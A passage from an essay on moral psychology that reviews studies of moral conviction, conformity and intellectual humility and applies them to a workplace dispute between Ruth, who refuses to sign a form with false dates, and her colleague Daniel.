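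Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested whether such convictions help people resist a majority. They studied students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. The students first stated privately how strongly they opposed these techniques and how much their opinion reflected their core moral values. Later, each student exchanged opinions by computer with four other people before a supposed group discussion. The four were fictitious, and the student always answered last. All four supported torture in one version of the study, while one of them slightly opposed it in the other.

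On a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support), the 163 students whose answers counted averaged −2.28 in private and −0.20 after seeing the other opinions. Eighty per cent softened their opposition, 17 per cent did not move, and 2 per cent became more opposed. When the students believed they had disconnected from the group and answered again in private, they averaged −0.23, so most were not just being polite. But they gave this answer within moments of their previous answer and still expected to meet the group, which may have discouraged them from contradicting themselves.

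Students with stronger moral convictions moved less towards supporting torture, even after Aramovich and colleagues allowed for how certain they were, how important they thought the issue was and how religious their opinion was. The effect was small. Conviction explained an additional 2 per cent of the differences between students. Each extra point on its five-point scale reduced the movement by about a third of a point, and a single ally made more difference than two extra points of conviction. A student with the highest possible conviction, but otherwise average, would still have moved about 1.7 points, compared with about 2.1 for the average student.

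The students who moved may have been responding reasonably to evidence, so the results don't show that they were weak or that the others were firm. Each student learned that most or all of a group of fellow students disagreed, which counts as evidence on a conciliatory view. Suppose a student began 90 per cent confident and regarded the others as independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time. Four dissenters should reduce her confidence to 64 per cent, but three dissenters and one ally should reduce it only to 80 per cent. The effect of having an ally could therefore come from a reasonable response to evidence or from relief at having company, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

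The study also can't distinguish firmness from dogmatism among the students who resisted, because nobody in the group gave reasons. A student who stayed at −3 might have changed her mind if she had heard a sound argument, or she might have ignored it.

The questionnaire measured only how closely an opinion was tied to a person's sense of right and wrong, so a high score doesn't show moral insight, even if most readers will think that the students who resisted were right about torture. A supporter of torture who believed that it saved innocent lives could have given the highest answer. The experimenters had too few supporters to analyse, so we don't know whether conviction would have made them equally firm. Aramovich and colleagues suggest that people experience moral convictions much like facts, don't want acceptance from people they consider immoral, and would feel ashamed if they failed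 to defend their convictions. This explanation doesn't depend on the convictions being true, and it could apply to both Ruth and Daniel.

According to the same research, people tend to keep their distance from others who don't share their moral views, so the stronger Ruth's conviction, the less she may want to spend an hour with Daniel. But when people hide an unpopular opinion, others overestimate how much agreement there is, and Aramovich and colleagues point out that people with strong convictions correct this by speaking up. So Daniel's dissent is useful to the firm even if he is wrong.

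### Conviction without accuracy

Factual questions have known answers, which makes it easier to test whether conviction makes people more accurate. Cao (2026), in *The Role of Moral Conviction in Neural, Attentional, and Metacognitive Processes*, asked people factual questions about subjects they moralised to different degrees, including capital punishment and binge-watching television. The correct answer sometimes favoured the participant's own side and sometimes the other. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

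Moral conviction made people more confident but no more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts went against a strongly moralised opinion. If Ruth feels sure that auditors rely on the dates of these forms, some of her confidence may come from her disapproval of lying rather than from what she knows about auditors.

Cao also describes an experiment by Keith Yoder and Jean Decety on how well people can tell when they are right. Participants judged simple images and rated their confidence, and some were much better than others at being confident only when they were correct. Moral conviction reduced conformity to a group more among those who were worse at this. Their resistance was therefore no sign that they were right on the moral question, though they may have been.

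Cao's experiments concern facts, and someone could be overconfident about whether executions deter crime and still be right that executions are wrong. But moral arguments usually depend on some facts, and conviction seems to make people worse at judging which of those facts they have right.

Cao summarises research that identifies two ways an opinion can become a moral conviction. People may come to feel an emotion such as disgust or guilt about something, or they may connect it with a principle they already hold, as when someone decides that eating animals violates the rule against causing harm. Ruth could ask how she came to her own conviction. If she can trace her view of the form to a principle, Daniel can question the connection. If she mainly feels that false records are dirty, she has less reasoning to offer him, though such a feeling can be well founded.

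*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of this field, concludes that moral beliefs held with great certainty can motivate a commitment to justice but also dogmatism, intolerance or even violence. Strength of belief and humility seem to be largely independent, so people may not need to hold their moral beliefs less strongly to be humble. Koetke and Schumann (2024), in *Is intellectual humility polarized too?*, combined nine samples totaling 3,248 people and found that intellectual humility was generally unrelated to how strongly people held their political beliefs.

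Dolan (2025), in *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds*, reports that in eight of the samples, humbler people identified very slightly less strongly with their ideology. In the ninth, humility was not significantly related to how certain participants said they were of their political views or how far they said those views reflected their core moral values. This is better evidence that conviction and humility can go together than the interviews with exemplars, because these participants were not selected for having both. But it still relies on self-reports, and an item such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" is easier to agree with in a survey than just after a colleague has accused you of cruelty.

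The finding need not conflict with Beebe and Matheson's, because the two studies asked about different things. A humble person can hold strong political beliefs and also think people should become less sure when a peer disagrees. She may not regard her political opponents as peers, or may already have taken their disagreement into account.

People devoted to reason are not necessarily open-minded either, and some may say they follow the evidence wherever it leads in order to attack their opponents. Marie and Petersen (2025) surveyed 4,800 Americans for *Moralization of Rationality Can Stimulate Sharing of Hostile and False News*. They argue that treating logical, evidence-based thinking as a moral value can make people more willing to share hostile political news, including false stories, whereas intellectual humility makes them less willing.

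### Telling the two apart in practice

If conviction makes people firm whether or not they are right, Ruth learns little from how firm she feels, and Daniel learns little from watching her refuse. They need to look at what changes her mind. Suppose a friend gives her ten arguments for signing, three good and seven bad. If she is firm but not dogmatic, the three good ones would move her, and if she is dogmatic, none would. If she is gullible, three of the bad ones might move her, and she would score as open to revision on a questionnaire as if she were firm. To tell gullibility from firmness, experimenters would have to vary the quality of the arguments, which neither the torture experiment nor Beebe and Matheson's cases did.

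Ruth can do something similar by writing down what she thinks about a difficult form, how sure she is and why, before she discusses it with anyone. If she is less sure after a meeting, she can check whether anyone gave her a reason she hadn't written down. If nobody did, she has responded either to her colleagues' opinions or to their disapproval. She can then ask whether those opinions would have affected her as much if she had read them in an anonymous note. The same test applies when she becomes more sure. After Helen came to agree with her, Ruth may have felt more confident than one more opinion justified, because she was no longer alone.

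She can also test the factual part of her case. Suppose she lists ten claims she is 95 per cent sure of, such as that the auditors compare dates across forms, and finds that four are false. If her confidence were well judged and the claims were unrelated, she would get four or more wrong in only about one such list in a thousand. She should pay most attention to facts that would help Daniel, since her conviction is most likely to make her misjudge those. She can't use the test to decide whether a false date matters more than Martin's job, but she may find that she has less support for her view than she thought.

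Other people can probably judge how she listens better than she can. A trainee who has brought her bad news, or a clerk who has corrected her, will know whether she looked at the file or at the clock. She should ask them about particular occasions, because "Am I open-minded?" is likely to get a polite answer. If Tom can remember the last time he changed her mind, and what he said to do it, that is better evidence of her open-mindedness than any score she could give herself.
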